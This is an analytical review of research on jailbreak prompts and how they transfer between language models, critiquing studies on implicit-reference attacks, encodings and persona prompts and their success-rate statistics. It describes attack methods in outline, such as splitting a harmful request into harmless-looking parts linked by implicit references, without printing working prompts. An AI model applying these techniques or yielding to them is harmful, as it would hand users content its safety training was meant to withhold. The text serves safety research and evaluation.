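# Transfer of jailbreak prompts between language models and the role of in-context learning

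## What are jailbreak prompts, implicit references and in-context learning?

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training was meant to prevent. People have written such prompts since ChatGPT was released to the public in late 2022, and researchers now keep large collections of them for testing new models. A prompt that works on one model often fails on another. The second model may refuse the request, or it may fail to infer what the request is. Both count as failed attacks, but only a refusal is evidence that the safety training worked. The two are hardest to tell apart when the prompt refers to its subject only implicitly, so that the model has to infer it from the surrounding text. Researchers usually classify the ability to do this as "in-context learning", a term that also covers several other abilities.

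### How safety training produces refusals

During pretraining, a developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model picks up facts, languages and file formats from this text, along with a good deal of harmful material. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, the developer trains it to make answers that human or AI raters prefer more likely.

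Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe how safety training uses the same two tools for a narrower purpose. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over answers, until a refusal is the most likely continuation of such a request. The harmful knowledge may well remain in the model. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, cite an analysis of one preference-optimisation method, which found that the model learned only a small offset, spread over its layers, and kept the toxic material. That is why rewording a request can be enough to get a harmful response. Ball and colleagues define a jailbreak as a change to the prompt that makes the model give a harmful response it had previously refused.

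### Two accounts of why it fails

The standard explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two ways in which safety training can break down.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. A prompt can exploit the conflict by making a refusal break a harmless-looking instruction or read as an implausible continuation. The researchers tested this idea by changing the part of an attack they thought responsible. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests when the attack restricted the wording of its answer, and with none when they reversed the restrictions. They traced the conflict to the training objective, which in the published training method behind GPT-4 penalises the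 model for drifting from its pretrained state while it learns to be safe. If that is right, a larger model trained in the same way will have the same conflict.

The second account, "mismatched generalisation", is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never addressed. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it, but its safety training had probably never included harmful requests in that form. The model complied with 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English.

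These results date from the spring of 2023, and the models tested have long since been replaced. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they could not see how the companies had trained the models. The two explanations also overlap, since they attribute part of the encoding result to the influence of an answer's first words on the rest, which falls under competing objectives.

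Both accounts are still in use. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis but describes the causes as insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that models withstand one at a time. Angell and colleagues, however, found that jailbreak prompts transfer more readily between models that represent harmless text in similar ways. They conclude that the problem lies partly in how models represent context, and not merely in safety training that fails to reach unfamiliar inputs. This is a fair challenge to mismatched generalisation as a complete explanation, but not a refutation, because two models that represent text alike may also have gaps in their safety training in the same places.

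### Three abilities under one name

In-context learning means picking up a task, a rule or a meaning from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues and illustrates it with a prompt that pairs a few English words with their French equivalents and ends on "cheese", which the model should follow with "fromage". In *A Survey on In-context Learning*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term only for predictions that a model makes from a context containing a few examples. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) defines it more broadly, allowing the prompt to contain instructions as well.

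*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the widest definition. In a task that requires a sequence of predictions, context matters if the best possible predictor that sees everything so far has a lower expected error than the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position in the sequence. Training on tasks where context matters will produce some kind of in-context learning. By this standard, even making a verb agree with a subject several words back is a modest case of in-context learning.

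Lampinen and colleagues want to show what these abilities have in common. For research on jailbreak prompts, the differences matter more, and three abilities in particular need to be distinguished.

The vocabulary exercise is a case of learning a rule from examples. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to translate into French, so the model has to infer the relation from the word pairs and apply it to a new word.

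A model needs no examples to follow instructions, only a prompt that describes the task. Long sets of instructions are difficult because the model has to keep track of every requirement. If the user asks for a four-paragraph summary with no technical terms and a third paragraph about costs, the model can miss any of these requirements even if it understands each one.

The remaining ability is working out what a phrase refers to. A recipe might say, "Whisk the eggs with the sugar and fold in the flour. Pour it into a lined tin and bake for half an hour." The word "it" is an implicit reference, an expression whose meaning the reader must recover from the surrounding text. Here "it" means the batter, not any of the separate ingredients. The first sentence never mentions batter, which exists only because of the steps described there. The second sentence also doesn't say what to bake, but a cook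 understands without noticing that it is the batter.

Recipes are full of such references. Ingredients change as the cook works on them, and the text refers to the altered product in various ways. *Annotation Guideline for RecipeRef*, by Fang, Druckenbrodt and colleagues, describes resolving these references as essential to fully understanding the text. *What does it take to bake a cake?*, by Fang, Baldwin and Verspoor, marks two kinds of link in recipes. In coreference, two expressions refer to the same thing, while in bridging, the second refers to something connected with the first but not identical to it. The batter is an example of bridging. Grammar alone is often not enough to determine what an expression refers to. Lampinen and colleagues use a well-known test item in which a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the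 suitcase, and the reader can tell this only from knowledge about objects and containers.

There is some evidence that these abilities are distinct in models as well as in definition. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, learning from examples first appears at around 100 billion parameters (another word for weights). Yet Lampinen and colleagues write that the far smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2 had already made substantial progress on items like the trophy and the suitcase. The comparison is rough, because researchers generally gave those early models extra training on the task first. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study which found that the internal components that carry a task through the model are mostly different for instructions and for examples. A high score on learning from examples is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a chain of references through a long prompt.

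*You Know What I'm Saying* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2024), the study that made implicit reference a topic in jailbreak research, describes an attack that divides a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately and connects them by implicit reference. It attributes the attack's success to the models' in-context learning. The attack as described does not depend on worked examples, so it relies on the models' ability to resolve references and follow instructions.

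### Refusal, misreading and compliance

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to decline all questions about cakes. A user gives the assistant the two recipe sentences and asks, "What will it look like when it comes out of the oven?" The assistant might refuse, saying that it cannot discuss cakes. It might misread "it" as the tin and describe a hot, empty tin, a response that neither declines nor answers the question the user meant. Or it might comply and describe a risen golden sponge, which is the only one of the three outcomes that the training was meant to prevent.

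Wei and colleagues sorted responses by hand in much this way. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined to engage with the harmful content, even if the model went on to answer some harmless part of the prompt. They counted any other response as compliance if it was both harmful and on topic for the original request, and labelled the rest "unclear". That class is somewhat wider than misreading, since it also includes responses that are on topic but contain nothing harmful. They did not grade the quality of the compliant answers because they were interested in whether the model refused.

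Most studies report a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which a judge records compliance. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain keywords, or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts the requests for which the attack reached its goal, however many attempts that took. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took these values from a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but allowed 392 responses per request for the first and only one for the second.

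So a high rate may reflect persistence. A low rate is ambiguous in another way, because the judge in our example who looks only for descriptions of sponge cake will give both the refusal and the hot tin a score of zero. In Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model, the attack success rate was 3% for harmful requests both in plain English and in code. But the model refused 97% of the plain requests and only 6% of the encoded ones. The other 91% of its responses to the encoded requests were unclear. It also failed a harmless encoded question whose answer was "unicorn", which suggests that it could not read the code.

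Unlike the first 3%, the second is almost no evidence about safety training, because a model that cannot read a request never has to decide whether to refuse it. Nor does it predict how a model that reads the code better would respond. GPT-4 could read the code, and it answered a third of the requests. Judges also make errors, and some score a confused response as a success.

### Four things called transfer

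Similar trouble attaches to the word "transfer", which researchers apply to four different findings.

In the simplest form of transfer, the same text works on another model. Angell and colleagues tested for this by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and giving all 10,329 resulting inputs to each of 20 models with public weights. Because nobody adapted the inputs to a particular model, differences between the models' results come from the models themselves or from chance. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers drew ten responses to each input.

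Sometimes only the method transfers from one model to another. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful request up to 20 times, and reported high success rates on four models. Such results show that the method can usually find a prompt that works on a given model, but they do not show whether any single prompt works on more than one.

Attackers can also optimise a prompt on one model and try it on another. An attacker with access to a model's weights can search automatically for text that jailbreaks it, then use that text on a commercial model that offers only a chat window. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define an attack as direct if the attacker builds it with the model under attack, and as a transfer attack if the attacker builds it with a different one. An optimised prompt may fail on the second model because the search fitted it to peculiarities of the first,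 a possible cause of failure that doesn't apply to handwritten prompts.

In the strict sense, a jailbreak prompt transfers when it is found on one model (the source) and also works on another (the target). This includes prompts optimised on the source model and fixed text that has already worked on it. Success with a rewritten prompt does not count as transfer, because the prompt is no longer the same.

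Wu and colleagues also had one model write the opening of a conversation and a second, more cautious model continue it. They took the higher success rate as a sign that their attack transfers. But the second model never had to accept the opening request, so the experiment measures how a model treats text that is already in the conversation. A model might refuse to write a passage but still agree to expand it.

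## What happened when implicit-reference prompts were tried on different models?

Wu and colleagues released their study in October 2024. Developers have since replaced the models it covers, so its success rates are out of date. The study now matters mainly for its argument that a model becomes easier to attack with implicit references as it gets better at understanding context. Its own figures support this well for very small models but hardly at all for large ones.

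Wu and colleagues tested the attack, which spreads a harmful request across harmless-looking parts, with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories of harm. For each model tested, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rewrote each request in this form, trying up to 20 versions until one worked.

Three judges evaluated the models' responses. Meta's Llama-3 70B labelled each response safe or unsafe, and this method had agreed with human judges 90.7% of the time. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a 10 counted as a success. A keyword rule checked for phrases typical of refusals.

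### Success rates on the four main models

The main test covered Llama-3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B, GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wu and colleagues put the 100 requests to these models directly, Llama-3 70B complied with one and the others with none. The table gives the results for the implicit-reference prompts as percentages, which are also counts because there were 100 requests.

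| Model | Llama judge, first attempt | Llama judge, up to 20 | Llama judge plus keyword rule | GPT-4 judge, first attempt | GPT-4 judge, up to 20 | GPT-4 judge plus keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 42% | 88% | 80% | 39% | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 49% | 90% | 80% | 28% | 81% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% | 85% | 49% | 95% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 94% | 90% | 51% | 93% | 88% |

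Wu and colleagues also tried an older method that only rewords the request, again with up to 20 rewrites. By the Llama judge's scoring, it succeeded for 83% of requests on GPT-4o but only 27% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Implicit references succeeded about equally often on both models, so whatever made Claude 3.5 Sonnet resist rewording did not visibly protect it against them. Mismatched generalisation would predict this if Anthropic's safety training had covered reworded requests but not divided ones, though Wu and colleagues could not inspect that training.

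Much of the attack's success comes from repeated attempts. On the first attempt, the Llama judge recorded compliance for between 42% and 59% of requests. If every request had the same 42% chance of succeeding against Llama-3 70B on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the attack would have succeeded for 1 − 0.58^5, or 93%, of requests after five attempts and for practically all of them after 20. The actual figure after 20 was 88%, so the requests must differ a good deal in difficulty. Many succeeded within a few attempts, but a dozen failed on all 20.

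Repeated attempts also make differences between models harder to see. On the first attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 17 points more vulnerable than Llama-3 70B. After 20 attempts, the gap was only six points because both models were close to the maximum. The first-attempt figure is therefore more useful for comparing models.

Repetition also magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge mislabels 1% of failed responses as successes, a request that fails 20 times still has about an 18% chance of being counted as a success (1 − 0.99^20). The 90.7% agreement rate does not show how many of the Llama judge's errors were of this kind. The choice of judge also changed the measured success rate. For Qwen-2 72B, it was 90% by the Llama judge, 81% by GPT-4, and 69% when a response had to satisfy both GPT-4 and the keyword rule. That 21-point range is three times the gap between the most and least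 vulnerable of the four models under the Llama judge.

Wu and colleagues suggested that some requests never succeeded because their harmful aims could not be divided into innocent-looking parts. They pointed to lower attack success on sexual content for most models, and to one subject that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to discuss even neutrally. This is plausible, but each of the ten categories has only about ten requests, so a single request changes a category's success rate by about ten percentage points.

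### Did the larger models understand more or refuse less?

Wu and colleagues then compared models of different sizes within three families and found that the larger ones were more vulnerable. They called this inverse scaling, a term for cases in which larger models do worse at something. Their explanation relies on two measurements: the success rate as judged by GPT-4, and the share of responses in which a keyword check found no refusal phrase. If the success rate rises with model size while the share without refusal phrases stays flat, the larger models must be producing the intended content more often when they respond, rather than refusing less often. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better understanding.

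The first two columns below are their figures. The other two come from simple arithmetic on them.

| Model | Judged success | Passed keyword check | Ratio of the two | Share of passing responses judged successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 35% | 87% | 0.40 | 25–40% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 67% | 92% | 0.73 | 64–73% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 80% | 93% | 0.86 | 78–86% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81% | 87% | 0.93 | 79% |
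| Llama-3 8B | 77% | 81% | 0.95 | 72–95% |
| Llama-3 70B | 84% | 88% | 0.95 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 92% | 0.95 | 86–95% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 92% | 1.03 | 95% |

The argument needs the probability that a response is harmful and on target given that the model did not refuse. The ratio cannot be that probability, because it exceeds 1 for GPT-4o, where GPT-4 judged 95 responses to be successes but only 92 passed the keyword check. GPT-4 must therefore have counted as successes at least three responses that the keyword check counted as refusals. This can easily happen, since the keyword list includes the word "illegal", and a model may call an act illegal and describe it anyway.

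The last column gives the share that the ratio only approximates. Qwen-2 0.5B, for example, had 35 successes and 13 responses that failed the keyword check. Anywhere from none to all of those 13 could be among the successes, so the true share is between 22 and 35 of the 87 responses that passed the check, or 25% to 40%. The largest model in each family doesn't need a range, because Wu and colleagues also reported how many of its responses satisfied both judges. These calculations assume that the counts describe the same 100 responses, which the paper does not make entirely clear.

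On that assumption, the three smaller Qwen-2 models support the explanation. The ranges do not overlap, so the share of passing responses that contained the intended content rose, from at most 40% at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 64% at 1.5 billion and at least 78% at 7 billion. The keyword check found few refusals at any of these sizes. Wu and colleagues also read some of the smallest model's responses and noticed that they tended to be unrelated to the context, which makes them misreadings of the prompt.

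The pattern stops at 7 billion parameters. Qwen-2 72B is ten times larger, but its success rate is only one point higher, and its share in the last column does not exceed the 7B model's range. If a gain in understanding drives the attack, that gain had ended by 7 billion parameters.

If anything, the Llama-3 results suggest the opposite of what Wu and colleagues concluded from the three families together. From the 8B to the 70B model, judged success and the share passing the keyword check both rose by seven points, and the ratio between them stayed at 0.95. Taken at face value, this means the larger model was more vulnerable because it refused less often.

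With only 100 requests per model, the seven-point difference between the 8B model's 77% and the 70B model's 84% could be due to chance. The standard error of a percentage measures how far it would typically be from its true value by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* requests, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 4.2 points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 70B model. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.6 points. The difference is therefore only 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance.

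The two GPT models seem to fit the explanation better. Both passed the keyword check 92% of the time, but judged success rose from 87% for GPT-4o-mini to 95% for GPT-4o, a difference of about two standard errors. The share in the last column may be no higher for GPT-4o, since the range for GPT-4o-mini extends to GPT-4o's figure. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of either model, so Wu and colleagues used what information they could find to class GPT-4o-mini as medium and GPT-4o as large.

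The overlap between the judges also gives some idea of how the attempts failed. By the GPT-4 judge, Llama-3 70B had 16 failures, nine of which contained a refusal phrase. Only one of Qwen-2 72B's 19 failures contained one, and none of GPT-4o's five did. So most of the failures on Llama-3 70B were probably refusals, while attempts on the other two models mostly failed in some other way.

Misreading the prompt is only one possible reason for a failed attack. According to Wu and colleagues, Llama-3 70B sometimes went along with a dangerous request but did not know enough to give an answer that the judge considered harmful. A response can also treat the right subject in a harmless way. Neither is a failure to understand what the prompt refers to, and a larger model might well avoid both without being any better at resolving references.

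### When one model continues another's text

Wu and colleagues' most direct claim about transfer comes from an experiment in which two models continued conversations begun by GPT-4o. They chose Llama-3 8B and Qwen-2 1.5B, which had relatively low attack success rates. Continuing from GPT-4o's text raised the rate from 77% to 81% on Llama-3 and from 67% to 71% on Qwen-2.

A rise of four percentage points is small for a sample of 100 requests. For Llama-3 8B, the two percentages have standard errors of 4.2 and 3.9 points, so their difference has a standard error of 5.8. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the standard errors are 4.7 and 4.5, and the difference has a standard error of 6.5. The observed rises are therefore 0.7 and 0.6 standard errors. A 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about 15 on Llama-3 8B, and from a fall of about nine to a rise of about 17 on Qwen-2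 1.5B.

This calculation treats the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 100 requests. Comparing the results request by request could be more sensitive, because it would cancel out differences in difficulty. The best case for the claim would be that four requests on Llama-3 8B changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

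The published percentages don't show whether the change on the two models was more than chance, because they don't include results for individual requests. Both models moved in the same direction, and if each change was four requests gained and none lost, the eight changes together would be hard to attribute to chance. But the totals fit equally well with 20 requests gained and 16 lost on each model.

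Wu and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet began the conversation itself, it often stressed that the activity was illegal and then declined to add detail. When the opening came from GPT-4o, which put less emphasis on illegality, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less firmly. This suggests that a model's own earlier warnings help keep it consistent, and that starting with another model's text removes those warnings. They gave no counts, but a larger experiment might still confirm the effect.

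A simpler explanation for Qwen-2 1.5B is that when a stronger model writes the opening, it links some of the scattered pieces and leaves the small model less to understand. Qwen's responses passed the keyword check 92% of the time, so refusals can account for at most eight of its 33 failures. A rise in success would then mean that GPT-4o had made up for the small model's weak comprehension, without changing its willingness to comply. If the missing warnings matter, the rise should come from fewer refusals, and if comprehension matters, it should come from fewer off-topic answers. Wu and colleagues reported only the total success rate.

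### What transferred, and which ability it needed

In the main experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the requests separately for each target model, so the results show that the method transfers, not that any fixed prompt does. This is still useful to developers deciding what to defend against, because blocking a list of known prompts would help little if attackers can generate new ones this easily. Wu and colleagues used the prompts that had succeeded on GPT-4o to test detectors, but they did not publish success rates for those prompts on the other three models.

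All the results also rely on a single rewriting model. Wu and colleagues found that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did not understand the rewriting task well enough to complete it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a later version of GPT-4o often declined to do it. The success rates therefore depend on whether the rewriter can and will do the task well, as well as on the target models. If a rewrite is clumsy, a target's failure to follow it may have little to do with the target's own ability.

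The claim about in-context learning is less well supported than the success rates. Wu and colleagues concluded that models with advanced in-context learning are more vulnerable, but they inferred that ability from model size and did not measure it in any model. Within a model family, larger models also usually know more, write better and follow long instructions more reliably, and developers may give them different safety training. Any of these differences could change the success rate, and comparing the three families cannot separate their effects from that of in-context learning.

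Since the attack depends on resolving references, the relevant test would measure how often each model can follow a harmless prompt with the same structure. If Qwen-2 0.5B could connect the scattered steps of a recipe, that would be evidence against the explanation.

It is also unclear from Wu and colleagues' results how much of the attack's success comes from the implicit references and how much from the format. They tested only writing tasks, and their prompts differed from a direct request in several ways at once, including their structure and the harmless material around the request. They did not report a comparison in which half of the prompts name the subject openly and everything else stays the same, which would isolate the effect of the references.

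### Results on newer models

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have since rebuilt the attack and tried it on newer models. They used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 jailbreak attacks into working code, checked each attack against its original result, then ran them all under the same conditions.

Fang and colleagues ran their replication on GPT-4o, with requests from JailbreakBench and a Llama-3 70B judge, as Wu and colleagues had. The rebuilt attack succeeded for 100% of requests, compared with 95% in the original. This result is not fully independent of the original, because Fang and colleagues sent an attack back for revision if its success rate fell more than ten points short of the published figure, as the first version of this one did. They did not send back attacks that exceeded the published figure, even one that did so by 20 points. This procedure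 pushes results up towards the published numbers or beyond them. The replication shows that others can reach the original rate, but also that an early version built from the same paper and code scored below 85%.

Their second test is more informative because it holds the conditions constant. Fang and colleagues ran the 30 attacks on ten models with requests from AdvBench, another public set, and had GPT-4o judge all the responses. On GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, the implicit-reference attack succeeded for 78% of requests. The average over all 30 attacks on that model was 29.5%, and six of the attacks never succeeded. A year of further safety training had evidently blocked some older methods but left this one largely effective.

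GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights that OpenAI also released in 2025, behaved very differently. Fang and colleagues group the implicit-reference attack with two others that put a request into a structured format, and the three had an average success rate of 2.1% on this model. One of the other two scored 2%, so the implicit-reference attack succeeded on at most about 4.5% of requests.

These results do not fit well with a simple link between size and vulnerability. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters, more than Llama-3 70B, on which Wu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the comparison, was the most vulnerable of the ten on average, and each of the 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests. Wu and colleagues had found this model too weak to rewrite requests for them, but that weakness evidently did not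 protect it from attack. The two studies used different test sets and judges, which could explain small gaps, but the gap of around 80 points between GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3 70B is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The success rate on GPT-OSS-120B was nearly zero probably because the model recognised the harmful request in the structured prompts and refused, rather than because it misread them. It complied with 82% of requests under a different attack that requires the model to reconstruct a disguised request in several steps, so it can piece together a hidden meaning, at least when the prompt explains how. However, Fang and colleagues reported only success rates and did not check this explanation by running harmless prompts of the same form.

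They suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which makes them more vulnerable to attacks in that form, while a developer is freer to make a research model more cautious. This is a guess about OpenAI's priorities that the experiment does not test. It would explain the contrast between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B even if both models understand the prompt equally well. It also attributes the contrast to the prompt's format, whose effect Wu and colleagues did not separate from that of the references.

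The later comparison also has limits. Fang and colleagues classify the implicit-reference attack as a method that produces a single prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed up to 20 rewrites, so the 78% on GPT-5.1 may not be based on the same number of attempts as the earlier rates. None of the ten models dates from 2026. Fang and colleagues too ran each method afresh on each model, although they describe the wide spread of results as limited transferability.

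## Which jailbreak prompts transfer between models, and what predicts it?

Unlike Wu, Fang and their colleagues, Angell and colleagues compared models on one set of fixed prompts, collecting ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 models. They concluded that two things predict transfer: how well a prompt works on the source model, and how similarly the two models represent harmless text. The study first appeared in June 2025, and its final version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is called *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

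The main result is about how well one model's responses predict another's, not how often prompts transfer. Prompts that attackers optimise on one model almost never transfer to models with thorough safety training.

### Strength on the source, success on the target

The 20 models had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Seven were versions of Meta's Llama 3, seven of Google's Gemma and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o-mini used a published scoring guide to score each response from 0 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the original harmful request).

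From the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ that a prompt received on a model, Angell and colleagues calculated two quantities:

strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₀

A prompt that scores 0.9 twice and 0 eight times has a strength of 0.18 and a success of 0.9. The researchers used strength for the source model to measure how reliably the prompt worked there. They used success for the target model, and counted a prompt as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

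Most studies draw only one response per prompt, which can be badly misleading. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single response could have put the prompt at either extreme. Even ten responses can miss a rare success, and Angell (2026) said in a talk about the study that ten was "nowhere near enough".

Because irrelevant answers also score 0, the scores do not separate misreadings from refusals.

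### Similarity on harmless text

Each layer of a language model represents each token in context as a long list of numbers. Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the last token's representation four-fifths of the way through the layers. They could not compare these lists directly between models, because the lists differ in length and numbers at the same position in two models' lists have no particular relation to each other.

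What they could compare was which instructions each model places close together. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the nearest representations and drew a link to each. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the sets of links for two models, then

similarity = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|

This is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

Suppose there are only four instructions, about baking a cake, baking bread, changing a tyre and fixing a brake, and each links to one neighbour. One model links the cake to the bread, the bread to the cake, the tyre to the brake and the brake to the tyre. A second model differs only in linking the tyre to the bread. Three of the five distinct links appear in both models, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

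When two models share a fraction *a* of each instruction's neighbours, their similarity is *a*/(2 − *a*). Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5, which corresponds to 67 shared neighbours out of 100. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005.

The researchers used harmless instructions so that the measure would not pick up refusals. However, they chose to measure four-fifths of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best. They therefore tuned the measure on the outcome it is meant to predict, so the reported correlation is likely to be somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

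### What the correlation measures

Angell and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had greater strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the successes from the failures.

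The AUROC doesn't measure how often prompts transfer. Suppose 10,000 prompts work on the source. If only the 100 strongest of them succeed on the target, the AUROC is 1, even though 99% of the prompts fail there. If 9,000 succeed and strength on the source makes no difference to which ones do, the AUROC is 0.5, even though 90% transfer.

Angell and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each pair of models against the pair's similarity. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, while less similar pairs had both low and high values. Angell described the correlation across all the models as loose, but it was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

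The plot shows 380 pairs but contains fewer independent observations. Similarity is the same in both directions, and the researchers averaged the AUROC over the two, so only 190 pairs are distinct, and each model appears in 19 of them. The tighter relationship among larger models is based on only six models, which make 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

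Angell noted that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because they share training data or because the developer trained one on the outputs of another. They may well share safety training too, in which case the same prompts could work on both for reasons unrelated to how they represent harmless text. A listener at the talk made a sharper version of this objection, arguing that a model just before its refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless text almost identically but respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that a correlation is more impressive when it appears even with harmless text. That is fair, but the example still shows that similarity in how models represent harmless text cannot fully explain transfer.

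Misreadings could also inflate the AUROC. If neither of two models can decode a cipher, all prompts in that cipher have a strength of about zero on the source and fail on the target. These failures then count as correct predictions in the AUROC. Two models with similar abilities would seem to share vulnerabilities, when the similarity is partly that neither can read the prompts. Labelling misreadings separately in the existing responses would show how much they affect the AUROC.

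*One Leak Away* (2025) studied much more closely related models, all fine-tuned from the same Llama-2 chat model. A classifier that used the original model's representations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak prompt would transfer to a fine-tuned model that was not in the classifier's training data.

### Making one model more like another

A correlation cannot show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity and test the effect on transfer. They used distillation, training the source model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the target model (the teacher). The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Its training data also included refusals it had written itself, which kept the extra training from weakening its safeguards.

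The researchers did this with three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours in 100. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 when Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B and when Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity.

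They then took the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs, whichever cut-off they used for "strong". Angell called the gains slightly marginal, though they were larger for the largest pair.

Distillation made the student a better guide to which prompts work on the teacher, but it did not make any prompt more effective against the teacher. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same throughout, so each prompt's success on the teacher could change only by chance. Distillation could change only which prompts counted as strong on the student.

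One persona prompt from the talk shows how this can happen. It had an average strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but much less effect on Llama-3.1 8B, and Qwen began to refuse it after learning from Llama. A prompt like this drops out of the group that is strong on the student. Because it was already weak on the teacher, the remaining prompts have a higher average strength on the teacher. In this case, Qwen picked up some of Llama's resistance as it became more similar to Llama. Angell presented this as a single interesting example, and added that when the researchers left refusals out of the training data, the student's safeguards broke down completely.

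A second experiment is better evidence of cause because it used new prompts. Angell and colleagues ran an automatic search for jailbreak prompts on each student before and after distillation. For all three pairs and at every cut-off, the prompts found on the distilled student were more successful on the teacher than those found on the student before distillation. Angell describes the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, nearly 50% in relative terms for the next, and greater still for the largest.

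Even so, distillation changes more than the similarity of representations. The student also picks up the teacher's phrasing and way of following instructions, which might explain why a prompt works on both models. A useful control would be to distil a student from an unrelated model and test its prompts on the original target. If their transfer improved just as much, resemblance to the target could not be the reason. When a listener asked whether the student's new resistance came from its particular teacher or from extra training in general, Angell said they did not have enough evidence to tell. With three pairs and one training run for each, the experiment makes a causal role for similarity more likely but does not isolate its effect.

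### Why do personas transfer better than ciphers?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers. A persona prompt wraps the request in a role or a story that makes answering it seem acceptable, while a cipher disguises the letters or words of the request. According to the paper, persona prompts transfer more often because they use natural language, which models represent in similar ways, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

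The other possibility is that many targets cannot decode the ciphers. Angell said that a disguise sometimes obscures a request so thoroughly that the model cannot identify it, and he showed a response that gave harmless information on a related subject. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to Wei and colleagues' encoded requests were of this kind.

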